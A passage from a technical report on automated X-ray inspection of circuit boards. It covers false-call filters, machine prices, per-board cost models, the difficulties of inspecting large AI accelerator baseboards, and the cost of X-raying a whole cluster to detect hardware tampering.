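A filter's performance also becomes harder to monitor once operators stop reviewing the joints it removes, because the factory no longer learns which of them were defective. The Siemens researchers suggest that a factory could send a random sample of the removed joints to an operator, but the sample must be large when defects are rare. If 1% of flagged joints are defective, and the filter removes 10% of those and 65% of the false calls, about one removed joint in 650 is defective. An operator would have to check about 1,900 removed joints for a 95% chance of finding at least one defect.

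### Recent research and makers' claims

No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many solder defects a learned filter wrongly discards on a factory's X-ray data. Recent research on other kinds of inspection uses similar second checks. For example, *InsightX Agent* (2025) describes a system for general industrial X-ray testing in which a model that handles text and images rechecks each suspected defect and can reject it or mark it as uncertain. In a factory, an "uncertain" category would let the program settle the clear cases and leave the rest to an operator.

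*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews several filters for other products and finds that they can greatly reduce false alarms. It also warns that filtering too aggressively may remove real defects.

Makers of inspection machines already sell programs that take over part of the operator's job. ViTrox's *A.I. VVTS* describes one for its optical and X-ray machines, and Electronics Media's *AI-Powered Vision Inspection Solutions at SEMICON India and Productronica India 2025* calls the company's review station "autonomous". For X-ray inspection, ViTrox advertises up to 95% accuracy in telling true defects from false ones.

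"Coverage" of up to 80% may mean that the program decides 80% of the flags and leaves the rest to people. It is unclear whether the escape rate of less than 0.1% is a share of the true defects or of all flags. In the first case, the program loses about a hundredth as many true defects as the research filters that keep 90% of them. In the second, if 15% of the flags are true defects, it could lose up to 0.7% of them. Either result would be far better than the published research, but ViTrox provides no test data.

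On its product page, *Opcenter Intelligence AOI FCR*, Siemens promises "high prediction accuracy" for its optical inspection filter. Siemens researchers found that accuracy is a poor measure for this task, but they tested their own models rather than this product, so their results don't show how well the filter works. A buyer would need to know what share of real defects the filter discards on later production data.

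In DoNews' promotional article *从Auto到AI，X光检测走向新蓝海* (2026), the head of the X-ray business at the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision makes the even stronger claim that detection rates now reach 99.9% or 99.99%. The claim covers X-ray inspection in general, from food to phone hinges, and the article gives no false-call rate. Demonstrating 99.99% would require testing about 30,000 known defects without a miss.

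He also says that a new product often goes from trial to mass production in one or two months, and that the company can train a model for an unfamiliar product with a few hundred images instead of thousands. Fast training would be most useful on new boards, where false calls are most common and operators have reviewed the fewest joints.

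## What an inspection costs per board

An X-ray inspection machine costs a factory about the same each year however many boards go through it, while the cost of reviewing and repairing flagged joints grows with the number of boards. The yearly machine cost depends on the machine's price, which is hard to find.

### What the machines cost

Manufacturers rarely publish prices for X-ray inspection machines. Bill Cardoso, chief executive of the manufacturer Creative Electron, criticises this secrecy in SMT007 Magazine's *X-Rayted Files* but gives no prices himself. He says a machine's cost depends mainly on the X-ray tube, detector, shielded cabinet and software. Tubes with a small focal spot and a high voltage are especially expensive, and large boards need large cabinets. Manually operated machines are among the cheapest.

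Public contracts give some prices. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *Germany-Frankfurt (Oder): Laboratory, optical and precision equipments (excl. glasses)* (2019), the German research institute IHP paid €178,683 for a system to test electronic assemblies and semiconductors, including installation and a day of training. Newcastle University's *(NU/1609-6) Supply of an X-ray Inspection System for Electronics Manufacture* (2021) gives a price of £251,088, with at least 12 months of warranty and maintenance. Neither notice specifies whether the system is 2D or 3D. Both buyers do research, so the machines are probably offline.

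Chinese machines appear to be much cheaper. The best sales data come from *关于2024年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange from the manufacturer Unicomp (日联科技). In 2024, Unicomp sold 740 chip and electronics X-ray machines for RMB 331.9 million, an average of about RMB 448,000 ($62,000) each. It made the X-ray tubes for 90% of them, which it says lowered its costs.

That average mixes 2D and 3D machines. The company reports that revenue from 3D machines rose by RMB 56.8 million, or 184%, which implies about RMB 87.6 million in 2024. It doesn't report how many 3D machines it sold. If they were 5% of units sold, their average price was about $329,000, and 2D machines averaged $48,000. At 10%, the averages were $164,000 and $51,000. The 2D estimate is therefore fairly firm, but the 3D estimate depends heavily on the assumed share.

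An undated sheet from Kanagawa Prefecture in Japan, *「X線ステレオ方式」を用いた電子回路基板検査装置*, describes a prize-winning ¥30 million machine from I-Bit that computes layers from several tilted views. The sheet recommends the machine for inspecting every board, at 2 seconds per field of view. It recommends CT systems, which it lists at ¥70–100 million and 5 minutes per field, for analysing failures. Current inline CT machines take about 3 seconds per field, so the comparison doesn't apply to them.

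Only one list price for an automated 3D machine appears to be public. *Agilent Technologies Doubles Throughput with New 5DX Series 3 X-ray Inspection System* (2000) gives $364,000 for one version of the 5DX, the laminography machine described earlier. That is roughly $700,000 in today's money, assuming US consumer prices have risen by about 90% since then.

The table gives rough ranges based on this evidence. It uses approximate exchange rates from the date of each price, and ¥100–150 to the dollar for the undated Japanese prices.

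| Type of machine | Rough price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2D offline | $50,000–350,000 | Low end: average estimated from Chinese sales, 2024. High end: British contract, 2021, type of machine not stated |
| 2D or 2.5D inline | $100,000–300,000 | No direct evidence; assumed to lie between cheap 2D machines and the Japanese machine at ¥30 million |
| 3D inline | $200,000–1 million | Japanese prices, undated; US list price of $364,000, 2000 |

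The top of the 3D range comes from CT systems that were too slow for a production line, so it is only a guide to the price of a fast inline machine.

### The formula

The cost per board is:

Cost = (D + M + X + F + P + S) / B + V + R

The first six terms are annual costs:

- D is depreciation, the purchase price divided by the years of use.
- M is maintenance.
- X is the cost of replacing X-ray tubes.
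- F is floor space.
- P is programming the machine for new board designs.
- S is the staff time needed to run the machine.

B is the number of boards inspected per year. V is the cost of reviewing flagged joints on each board, and R is the cost of repairing good joints that the operator confirms as defective. The formula leaves out interest on the purchase price and repairs to truly defective joints, which the factory would often have to make anyway.

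The number of boards depends on the cycle time T in seconds, the hours h that the factory operates each year and the share u of those hours in which the machine is inspecting:

B = 3,600 × h × u / T

#### A worked example

The example assumes a $500,000 inline 3D machine, near the middle of the range above, in a factory that operates 6,000 hours a year. The machine is inspecting for 80% of that time and takes 35 seconds per board, the time Omron reported for a customer's automotive board. It therefore inspects about 494,000 boards a year.

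| Annual cost | Inputs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $500,000 over seven years | $71,400 |
| Maintenance and tubes | 6.4% of the price | $32,000 |
| Floor space | 10 m² at $200 per m² | $2,000 |
| Programming | 20 new designs, 16 hours each, at $36 an hour | $11,500 |
| Staff to run the machine | 600 hours at $36 an hour | $21,600 |
| Total | | $138,500 |

The hourly rate and the machine's lifetime come from *マイクロフォーカスX線透過装置* (2019), a price list from a public laboratory in Miyagi Prefecture, northern Japan. The laboratory charged ¥3,900 (about $36) an hour for staff help. It was still renting out its X-ray machine almost seven years after installing it, so seven years is a reasonable minimum for the lifetime.

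The maintenance rate comes from a 2025 notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. The buyer set a maximum of £750,000 for X-ray inspection equipment with a two-year warranty. It estimated a total of £1.23 million including later maintenance, consumables, accessories and upgrades, with options to extend the contract for up to ten years. Spread over ten years, the extra £481,000 is 6.4% of the purchase budget per year. That rate may be too high for a factory that doesn't buy the upgrades, and the equipment may differ from a circuit board inspection machine.

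The 6.4% includes replacement tubes, because no manufacturer appears to publish a price for them. Sealed tubes eventually wear out, although Nidec's *Ultra High-speed CT X-Ray Inspection Solution* advertises them as maintenance-free. If a new tube cost $50,000 and lasted five years, it would add about 2 cents per board.

The floor space allows for access around a machine like the X Line 3D, which occupies about 2.5 m² according to GÖPEL electronic. A 5DX listing on Kitmondo, a marketplace for used machinery, claims that an experienced user can usually program a whole panel in under a day, and the example allows a second day for reducing false calls. The rent, the number of new designs and the 600 hours of staff time are assumptions.

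Dividing $138,500 by 494,000 boards gives 28 cents per board. The other two costs depend on false calls. Suppose each board has 5,000 joints and the machine's false-call rate is 500 ppmJ. Each board then averages 2.5 false calls. If an operator takes 10 seconds to review each one, at $36 an hour, review costs 25 cents per board. If operators mistakenly confirm one false call in 1,000 and each repair costs $50, needless repairs add about 13 cents. The total is 66 cents per board.

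In this example, reviewing and repairing good joints therefore costs more than the machine. The total is also very sensitive to operators' mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed one false call in 100, needless repairs would cost $1.25 per board and the total would rise to $1.78. Repairs could also introduce defects that go undetected. Groome explains that factories don't usually reinspect repaired boards, because neither X-ray nor optical machines can reliably judge a hand-soldered joint, which has a different structure from one made in an oven.

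### How utilisation changes the result

The table keeps the annual costs the same and changes only the number of boards.

| Share of hours in use | Boards per year | Machine, programming and staff | Total per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 494,000 | $0.28 | $0.66 |
| 40% | 247,000 | $0.56 | $0.94 |
| 10% | 62,000 | $2.24 | $2.62 |
| 1.6% | 10,000 | $13.85 | $14.23 |

The total in the last row is somewhat too high, because a factory with so few boards would need less staff time. Even with no staff to run the machine, it would be about $12 per board.

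A machine can have low utilisation even on a busy line. If the line delivers a board every 70 seconds, a machine that needs 35 seconds per board will be idle half the time. A faster machine would not reduce the cost per board, because it would only be idle for longer.

Faster inspection reduces the cost per board when boards are waiting. Agilent's x6000 demonstration cut a board's inspection from about 270 seconds to 65. With the annual costs and 80% utilisation from the example, that would lower the machine, programming and staff cost from about $2.16 to $0.52 per board. According to I-Connect007, Agilent also claimed 20% more uptime, which would lower the cost further if the factory had enough boards to inspect.

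#### Paying someone else

A factory with few boards can rent an X-ray machine or send its boards out for inspection. Miyagi Prefecture's laboratory charges ¥1,800 (about $17) an hour for the machine alone, or ¥5,600 (about $51) for an inspection by its staff. A company that repairs BGA boards offers an ordinary X-ray image for ¥4,000 and CT slices for ¥10,000 on Ipros, a Japanese site listing industrial products and services.

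These prices are far above 66 cents because a person has to set up and examine each board. At $51 per board, using the laboratory is still cheaper than owning the example machine if the factory needs fewer than about 2,700 inspections a year. The comparison is rough because the laboratory's machine is much smaller and a public laboratory may charge less than its full costs.

### Groome's model

Groome looks at the whole cost of testing, including the savings from finding defects early. His undated article models a low-volume manufacturer in North America or Europe that makes 10,000 boards a year. Each board is worth $5,000 and has 2,000 components and 15,000 solder joints. The defect rates are 235 per million joints and 160 per million components, so an average board has about 3.5 solder defects and 0.3 electrical defects.

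Without X-ray inspection, boards go straight to in-circuit test and then to functional, environmental and system tests. Finding and repairing a defect costs much more at each later stage, so an X-ray machine before in-circuit test can save money by catching defects earlier.

Groome compares two X-ray machines, one using laminography with a false-call rate of 4,000 ppmJ and the other using off-centre tomosynthesis with a rate of 500 ppmJ. Dividing his total costs by 10,000 gives the cost per board.

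| | No X-ray | Laminography, 4,000 ppmJ | Tomosynthesis, 500 ppmJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects the machine finds per board | – | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| False calls per board | – | 60 | 7.5 |
| Defects passed on to in-circuit test, per board | About 3.85 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Annual cost | $588,969 | $726,153 | $491,024 |
| Cost per board | $58.90 | $72.62 | $49.10 |

The first machine adds $13.72 per board and the second saves $9.79, even though both find the same number of real defects.

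#### Why false calls change the sign

The difference starts with the operator. An average board has about 3.85 defects, of which the machines find 3.42 and miss about 0.43. Any other defects that reach in-circuit test must be ones the operator dismissed. These amount to 0.34 defects per board with tomosynthesis, or 10% of those the machine found, and 0.85 with laminography, or 25%. Groome doesn't state these percentages, but his results imply them.

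The extra false calls therefore cost money because operators spend more time on review, send more good joints for repair and dismiss more real defects, which then cost more to find at later tests. The two machines differ by 525,000 false calls and $235,129 a year, or about 45 cents per extra false call. At 10 cents per review, as in the earlier example, review accounts for only about $52,500 of the difference. Most of the rest would have to come from needless repairs, scrapped components and the 5,100 extra defects that reach in-circuit test.

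If costs rise in a straight line between the two false-call rates, X-ray inspection breaks even at:

500 + 3,500 × 97,945 / 235,129 ≈ 1,960 ppmJ

This is about 29 false calls per board, near the top of the range that Mendez and colleagues considered good practice. In Groome's model, an average factory could therefore easily lose money on X-ray inspection while a careful one saved money. The straight line is an approximation, because operators' attention may drop suddenly once false calls become too frequent.

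The assumption that operators dismiss more defects when there are more false calls matters as much as the false-call rate, and the experiment with 95 operators didn't establish it. If operators dismissed 10% of defects at both false-call rates, laminography would still cost more than tomosynthesis, but the gap would be smaller.

#### Does the model include the machine?

Groome lists the costs as verification, repair, scrap, retesting and field failures, so they probably exclude the price of the machine. The saving of $97,946 a year would then have to cover that price.

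Under the assumptions in the worked example, depreciation and maintenance on a $500,000 machine come to about $103,400 a year, or $10.34 per board. That is more than the saving of $9.79, so the factory would lose about 55 cents per board even with the machine that makes few false calls. At the 5DX's price of $364,000, the cost would be $7.53 per board and the factory would save $2.26. Programming, staff and floor space would reduce that saving. At 10,000 boards a year, the machine would be idle most of the time, so a manufacturer with more boards could have a much lower cost per board.

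#### Field failures and the choice of machine

How field failures are counted could change the result even more. Groome calculates that the defects missed by every test except X-ray would cost about $100 million a year in failures and returns, twice the value of the boards. He thinks the real figure is much lower because many defects never cause a failure. For example, a chip with several power connections may work without one of them.

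His total without X-ray is under $600,000, so field failures can account for at most 0.6% of that $100 million. If the share were actually 2%, field failures alone would cost $2 million a year. A machine that prevented a tenth of them would save another $200,000 a year, enough to make even laminography worthwhile. The model's savings come largely from catching defects that a later test would have found anyway, whereas weak joints that still conduct cost money mostly in the field.

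Groome worked for Teradyne, which sold the off-centre tomosynthesis machines that do best in the model. He gives false-call rates of 2,000–10,000 ppmJ for laminography and "almost always below 500" for tomosynthesis, without published test data. In the Flextronics head-in-pillow tests, the three tomosynthesis machines had false-call rates of 492 to 5,900 ppm. Those were small tests of one difficult defect, but several results exceeded the break-even rate of 1,960. The model is therefore better evidence that false calls matter than that tomosynthesis pays for itself.

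### Every board or a sample

A factory should inspect every board if catching the defects saves more than the inspections cost. If each defect caught saves $500, the machine has to catch one per 760 boards to break even at 66 cents per board, or one per 35 boards at $14.23. The saving is how much more the defect would have cost without X-ray inspection, so if in-circuit test would have found it for $20 more, catching it by X-ray saves $20.

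This favours full inspection of expensive boards, products whose failure could injure someone, and boards with many hidden joints. Car parts are a common example. Evertiq's *Continental Automotive USA choses X-ray inspection systems from Goepel* reports that Continental bought two X Line 3D machines for its plant in Seguin, Texas, after several months of evaluation. According to the article, the machines inspect every solder joint on both sides of the board without slowing the line.

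Most industrial users have chosen sampling instead. The head of Hikvision's X-ray business says in DoNews that the machines have mostly stayed in laboratories and quality departments, and that even a very large company may own only a few. He blames their cost relative to the benefit and the lack of software that can judge images at production-line speed. Solder inspection is a partial exception, because older software could handle 60–70% of what the industry needed.

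Once a factory has bought a machine, inspecting fewer boards lowers the cost less than proportionally, because the annual costs stay the same. In the worked example, inspecting one board in ten would lower the average cost from 66 cents to about 32 cents per board produced. If the machine inspected a tenth of the boards from each of ten similar lines, the cost would fall to about 7 cents per board produced. The factory would also avoid buying nine more machines, but it would miss most isolated defects.

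A factory can also inspect every board but skip parts with no history of defects, as Flextronics did in Shanghai. This reduces both cycle time and false calls, but a skipped part could start to fail unnoticed.

Automation could make full inspection cheaper, but the benefit depends on volume. ViTrox advertises AI for programming its X-ray machines and for reviewing flagged joints. In the worked example, at 494,000 boards a year, programming costs only 2 cents per board and review costs 25 cents, so automating review would save far more than automating programming. At 10,000 boards a year, programming costs $1.15 per board, which is more than review.

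## What changes on an accelerator board

The boards in the earlier examples covered a few hundred cm² and had one or two large BGAs. NVIDIA's baseboard for eight AI accelerators covers about 2,300 cm² and weighs at least 24 kg. Most inline X-ray machines can't accept it with its heat sinks attached, and imaging all of it takes minutes instead of seconds.

### Modules, baseboards and combined boards

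An accelerator module is a small board that usually carries one AI chip package. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, defines a common 102 by 170 mm format for modules of up to 1,000 watts in its *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification*. The accelerator sits on the top face, under a heat sink or a liquid-cooled cold plate. Two connectors on the bottom face plug into a larger board, and each has 688 pins soldered to the module with a ball grid. Metal stiffeners support the module.

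A baseboard holds several modules and connects them to one another. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes NVIDIA's version, which carries eight GPU modules and four switch chips, and estimates its weight at 31.8 kg with all heat sinks. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* later gave 24 kg. That figure probably includes heat sinks too, because NVIDIA counts thermal parts among the product's components. According to the Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP*, the group's open baseboard will follow NVIDIA's specification, so the specification's dimensions should also apply to other companies' hardware.

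Newer systems also combine CPUs and accelerators on one board. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the "Bianca" board in NVIDIA's GB200 systems has two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace CPU. Each server tray holds two of these boards, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*.

| | OAM module | HGX baseboard, eight GPUs | GB200 board |
|---|---|---|---|
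| Size | 102 × 170 mm | 553 × 416 mm | Not given |
| Area | 173 cm² | 2,300 cm² | Not given |
| Height with heat sinks | Depends on the cooling | 153 mm | Not given |
| Weight with heat sinks | Not given | 24–31.8 kg | Not given |
| Copper layers | About 20 (estimate) | 20–32 (estimate) | Not given |

The layer counts come from weak sources. BestHub, a site that republished a market analysis, gives 20 layers for a module and 26 for a baseboard. The circuit board maker NextPCB gives a typical range of 20 to 32 for baseboards. TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs* (2025) reports 24 layers for the switch tray in NVIDIA's latest servers, the Rubin generation, and up to 104 for the midplane and some other boards, which replace cables.

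Chip packages have also grown. I-Connect007 reports that speakers at an industry event in May 2026 described accelerator BGAs with 20,000 to 30,000 solder balls, and that one demonstration used a package about 150 mm square that weighed nearly 500 grams. BestHub estimates that an older generation of GPU packages measured 70 to 100 mm.

If each of eight modules had a 20,000-ball package, the packages would have 160,000 joints. The connectors would add about 11,000 on the modules and another 11,000 on the baseboard, bringing the total to roughly 182,000 before counting any small parts. This estimate, which combines figures from different products, is about twelve times the 15,000 joints on the board in Groome's cost model.

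The spacing between balls matters as much as their number. In an even grid, 20,000 balls under a 150 mm package would be about 1.1 mm apart. Bill Cardoso of Creative Electron said at the same event that spacings are approaching 0.4 mm or less. At 0.4 mm, 20,000 balls would fit under a package 57 mm square, so the largest packages and the finest spacings probably belong to different products. If a ball is half as wide as the spacing, a 0.4 mm grid has balls 0.2 mm wide, which is ten pixels across at 20 µm per pixel and 18 at 11 µm.

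### Copper and heat sinks

Extra copper blocks more of the beam. The table extends the earlier absorption estimate to thicker metal and adds a higher X-ray energy. At 100 keV, it uses standard mass attenuation coefficients of 0.458 cm²/g for copper and 1.68 cm²/g for tin. It assumes solid copper layers 0.035 mm thick, which overstates the metal in a real board because manufacturers etch much of the copper away.

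| Metal in the beam | Passes at 50 keV | Passes at 100 keV |
|---|---|---|
| Solder ball, 0.5 mm | 3% | 54% |
| 26 copper layers, 0.91 mm in total | 13% | 69% |
| 104 copper layers, 3.64 mm in total | 0.03% | 23% |
| Copper base of a cold plate, 5 mm (assumed) | 0.001% | 13% |

Higher-energy X-rays get through the copper more easily but reduce the contrast of the solder. A solder ball that removes 97% of the beam at 50 keV removes only 46% at 100 keV. The detector needs about 1.5 times the exposure at 100 keV, and nearly eight times at 50 keV, to collect as many X-rays through 26 copper layers as through none.

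A real beam contains many energies, which causes a further problem called beam hardening. Copper absorbs the low-energy X-rays first, so the rest of the beam passes through solder more easily. A ball under a copper plane can then look paler than an identical ball beside the plane, and software that measures solder by brightness may underestimate the amount. Cardoso listed beam hardening from heavy copper planes among the main difficulties with AI hardware.

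Machine specifications may not reflect these conditions. ViTrox's product page for the *V810Ai S2 XLW*, a machine that takes very large boards, lists a minimum joint spacing of 0.3 mm. That limit applies when nothing near the joint absorbs X-rays except what is in "a typical multi-layer printed circuit board", which isn't the case for an accelerator module with its heat sink attached.

Manufacturers use more powerful X-ray tubes to inspect through thick metal. GÖPEL electronic uses a 130-kilovolt, 65-watt tube in its Multi Line AXI, and Omron's *High-speed CT X-ray automated inspection system VT-X850* advertises a high-power tube for parts with thick heat sinks or shielding. Viscom's *Automatic X-ray Inspection for Large Assemblies on Workpiece Carriers* claims that the company's 130 or 180 kilovolt tubes can inspect very solid electronics without damaging components, but gives no radiation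 dose figures.

### Overlap, warping and stacked memory

Modules have solder joints on both faces. The centres of an OAM module's two connectors are 107 mm apart. If the accelerator sits midway between them, a 100 mm package reaches almost to the centre of each connector, and many of its joints lie above connector joints. A smaller package overlaps the connectors less.

Once the module is plugged in, the X-rays also pass through the mating connectors and the baseboard. The connectors hold the two boards 5 or 8 mm apart, so 3D methods can separate their layers more easily than they can separate the two faces of one board. The extra metal still absorbs X-rays and adds noise to every layer.

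Warping makes it harder to find the right layer. ViTrox's large-board machine accepts boards that bow downward by less than 2 mm or upward by less than 1 mm. With a feature ViTrox calls PSP, those limits rise to 3 mm and 1.5 mm. In the earlier double-sided test case, the joints on the two faces were 2 mm apart, so a 2 mm bow could put one face's joints at the height where the machine would image the other's, unless its software measures the bow and corrects for it. Omron says its machine adjusts the inspection planes automatically.

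Large packages bend as well. If one corner of a package sits 0.2 mm higher than the opposite corner, a flat layer that passes through the pads at one corner will pass through the middle of the 0.4 mm balls at the other. The software needs a tilted or curved layer to compare the joints fairly. A corner that lifts in the oven can also leave open or head-in-pillow joints. Factories try to prevent these defects before soldering. At the May 2026 event, a placement machine checked the spacers on the board and then measured the flatness of the package before placing it.

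Stacked memory adds small joints inside the package. NVIDIA's Rubin package has two very large chips and eight stacks of memory, according to SemiAnalysis. In the graphics processor wafer that Dreier and Hållstedt scanned, the solder bumps in the memory stack were 20 µm wide. A scan with 8 µm voxels can check the joints between package and board, but it can't show the shape of these bumps, which are only two and a half voxels wide.

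Some machines can image at finer resolution, but inspection then takes longer. TRI offers resolutions from 2 to 20 µm on its TR7600 SIII Plus and says the machine can inspect the bumps, 70 to 140 µm across, that join a chip to its package. Inspecting a 150 mm package at 2 µm with the detector of GÖPEL's Multi Line AXI would require 841 fields, which would take about 28 minutes at 2 seconds per field.

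### Which machines can take the board

An HGX baseboard with its heat sinks exceeds at least one limit of most large-board machines. *Fully Automated Inline X-ray System with Special Rapid Transport for Heavy Assemblies* describes a Viscom machine included in the table.

| Machine | Largest board | Weight limit | Height limit | Complete HGX baseboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GÖPEL Multi Line AXI | 810 × 535 mm | 25 kg | 105 mm | Too tall; too heavy at 31.8 kg |
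| TRI TR7600 SIII Plus | 800 × 350 mm | 12 kg | Not given | Too wide and too heavy |
| ViTrox V810Ai S2 XLW | 1,321 × 1,321 mm | 25 kg | 14–50 mm above the board | Too tall; too heavy at 31.8 kg |
| Viscom iX7059 Heavy Duty | 500 × 500 mm | 40 kg | Not given | Too long |
| Omron VT-X850 | 610 × 515 mm | Under 40 kg | 95, 230 or 335 mm, depending on version | Fits in the two taller versions |

At 24 kg, the baseboard would be just within the weight limits of the GÖPEL and ViTrox machines, but ViTrox includes any carrier in the weight, so a carrier heavier than 1 kg would exceed its limit. Viscom's *iX7059 Device Inspection* takes objects of up to 200 kg in some configurations, so a stronger conveyor can solve the weight problem. The machine's clearance above the object is only 50 mm.

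Height is harder to accommodate, because tall parts keep the X-ray tube away from the board, which limits resolution. ViTrox's machine allows 50 mm of clearance above the board at a resolution of 19 µm, 31 mm at 15 µm and 14 mm at 11 µm. Omron's machine offers resolutions of 15 to 30 µm, but its taller versions appear to start at 25 µm. The taller versions could therefore take the complete baseboard, but with less detail on each joint. TRI (2025) advertises a newer machine whose tube can get exceptionally close to the board, which helps only if the board has no tall parts on that side.

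A factory can avoid most of this by X-raying boards straight after soldering, before fitting the heat sinks. A bare module is small enough for any machine in the table, and a bare baseboard is much lighter and flatter than a complete one. TRI's 350 mm width limit would still rule out the baseboard.

In a data centre, the heat sinks or cold plates are already in place. An HGX baseboard has 17 mounting screws, and 32 more hold the eight GPU modules. Taking it apart carries some risk, because many OAM modules have exposed silicon that can break under uneven pressure. The OAM specification recommends tightening the heat sink screws diagonally and in stages. Connector wear is less of a concern, since NVIDIA rates the baseboard's connectors for 200 insertions and removals.

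### Time per board

No manufacturer or factory appears to have published a measured X-ray inspection time for an accelerator board. The estimate below uses the earlier time model with GÖPEL's detector to calculate times from published board dimensions. It assumes 10 seconds of handling and 2 seconds per field at every pixel size, although GÖPEL advertises less than 2 seconds per field only at 8 µm.

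| Pixel size | Width of field | 500 × 500 mm board | HGX baseboard | OAM module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 µm | 21 mm | 21 min | 19 min | 100 s |
| 11 µm | 28 mm | 11 min | 10 min | 58 s |
| 15 µm | 39 mm | 5.8 min | 5.7 min | 40 s |
| 20 µm | 52 mm | 3.5 min | 3.5 min | 26 s |

The Limtronik factory example gives a similar lower figure. Its GÖPEL machine covered about 14 cm² per second. At that rate, a 500 by 500 mm board would take 3 minutes. At 11 µm, the model covers about 4 cm² per second. A reasonable range for a large accelerator board is therefore 3 to 11 minutes.

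This covers one bare board. If technicians remove the eight modules and X-ray them separately, the full set needs nine inspections. Assuming the modules have OAM dimensions, these take about 7 minutes of machine time at 20 µm or 18 minutes at 11 µm, which is roughly 1 to 2 minutes per accelerator. Removing and refitting the parts could easily take longer than the X-rays.

Each field could take much longer than 2 seconds. Omron's 3.2 seconds would raise the 11-minute figure to about 17. The planar CT machine in Flextronics' test on stacked packages took 16 seconds per field. At that rate, a 500 by 500 mm board would take 27 minutes at 20 µm instead of 3.5. Thick copper also increases the time per field because it requires longer exposures, and a heavy board may need gentler acceleration between fields.

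Inspecting less of the board saves the most time. Assuming a module's package is 80 mm square, imaging only the package at 11 µm takes nine fields instead of 24 and cuts the total time from 58 to 28 seconds. The module's connectors and smaller parts would then go unchecked.

Faster loading, such as ViTrox's two-lane design, saves little time on a large board. On an HGX baseboard at 11 µm, handling takes only 10 of about 610 seconds, so overlapping all of it with imaging would save less than 2%. Two lanes are more useful for single modules, where handling takes 10 of 58 seconds at the same resolution.

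### AXI in AI server production

Manufacturers were selling X-ray machines for AI hardware in 2025 and 2026, but little public evidence shows how factories use them. Omron lists generative AI and data centre boards among the applications for its CT machines. In a November 2026 interview with I-Connect007, a Viscom sales executive named large, heavy AI boards as a current inspection challenge. *ViTrox rides AI demand, expands Taiwan push as Malaysia semiconductor base grows* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that ViTrox is expanding in Taiwan, where AI is giving equipment suppliers more to gain or lose.

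ViTrox says its machines can inspect dense ExaMAX connectors through heavy shielding. NVIDIA's baseboard has eight of these connectors along one edge, with 944 contacts in total. They are press-fit connectors, whose pins grip the inside of plated holes without solder, so the machine has to look for bent or missing pins instead of bad solder joints.

ViTrox also specifies a false-call rate of 500 to 1,000 ppm for its large-board machine. At that rate, the machine would flag 10 to 20 good joints as defective on a package with 20,000 balls, or 80 to 160 across eight such packages. The specification doesn't describe the test boards, and heavy copper could raise the rate.

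Server makers have published less. NVIDIA describes how Wistron, which builds AI servers, trains inspection models for its soldering lines on artificial images of defects. QCT, another server maker, plans to use the same technique throughout its server production. Neither account mentions X-rays, and no server maker appears to have disclosed what share of its accelerator boards it X-rays.

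## Time, machines and money for a whole cluster

Eight X-ray machines could image every board in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in about a month. The machines would cost around $4 million, a tiny share of the cluster's cost. If the boards are already installed in a data centre, removing and reinstalling them would probably cost more than the X-ray work.

### Why anyone would image every board

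A buyer may want to confirm that new hardware matches its design and that nobody has added, removed or swapped a part on the way from the factory. Governments might want the same assurance under an international agreement on AI. For example, if the agreement relied on accelerators with built-in monitoring, an owner could try to disable the monitoring.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists inspecting chips for signs of tampering as one way to verify compliance. Its main precedent is the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material. Each seal has a unique identifier, and inspectors check during visits whether anyone has opened it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a similar standard in AI hardware, under which tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible.

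Inspection could also start sooner than some of the alternatives, because X-ray machines are already on sale. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

Other proposals assume that inspection can do less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that on-site inspections would catch some tampering but that there is a clear limit to how thorough they can be. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system for rival states, uses inspection to check that equipment is wired and installed correctly. Even after inspection, the system treats as untrusted any chip that the inspecting side did not make. X-ray imaging suits this limited role because, with pixels of 8 to 20 µm, it can show an extra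 chip on a board but not a changed circuit inside a chip.

Server makers already offer checks that need no imaging. Lenovo Press' *Introduction to Intel Transparent Supply Chain on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* describes a file, unique to each motherboard, that lists every component down to the smallest. Dell ships servers with an encrypted "as-built" certificate that the customer can compare with the delivered hardware. *With the Chip War Raging, Data Centers Must Take Note*, a contributed article in Data Center Knowledge, argues that detailed records for every board must become normal. These records are much cheaper than imaging, but the comparison might miss an added part that doesn't identify itself to the server's software, even though the part would still absorb X-rays.

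### Apple's sealed servers

The closest working example appears to be at Apple, which runs some of its AI features on its own servers and promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the user's data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the factory inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. Staff then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering.

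When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams check them again using independent records, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a server's certificate only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

Apple doesn't name the imaging method, so it could be photography instead of X-ray, and it gives no times or costs. The example shows that a large company considers it practical to image every server, but it doesn't help estimate the cost of X-raying them.

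The auditor EY has examined the later steps, and its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over this process were effective in the year to 30 April 2026. Each server has to pass five checks before it gets its certificate, and one session may cover thousands of servers. The checks aim to confirm that a server arrived exactly as it left the factory.

Apple also has advantages that most buyers lack. It designs the hardware, so it knows what a correct board looks like, and its boards may be small. According to Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5*, leaked photos that Apple hasn't confirmed appear to show compute modules on separate cards, with eight M5 chips on one carrier. Such cards would be easier to image than a 24 kg baseboard.

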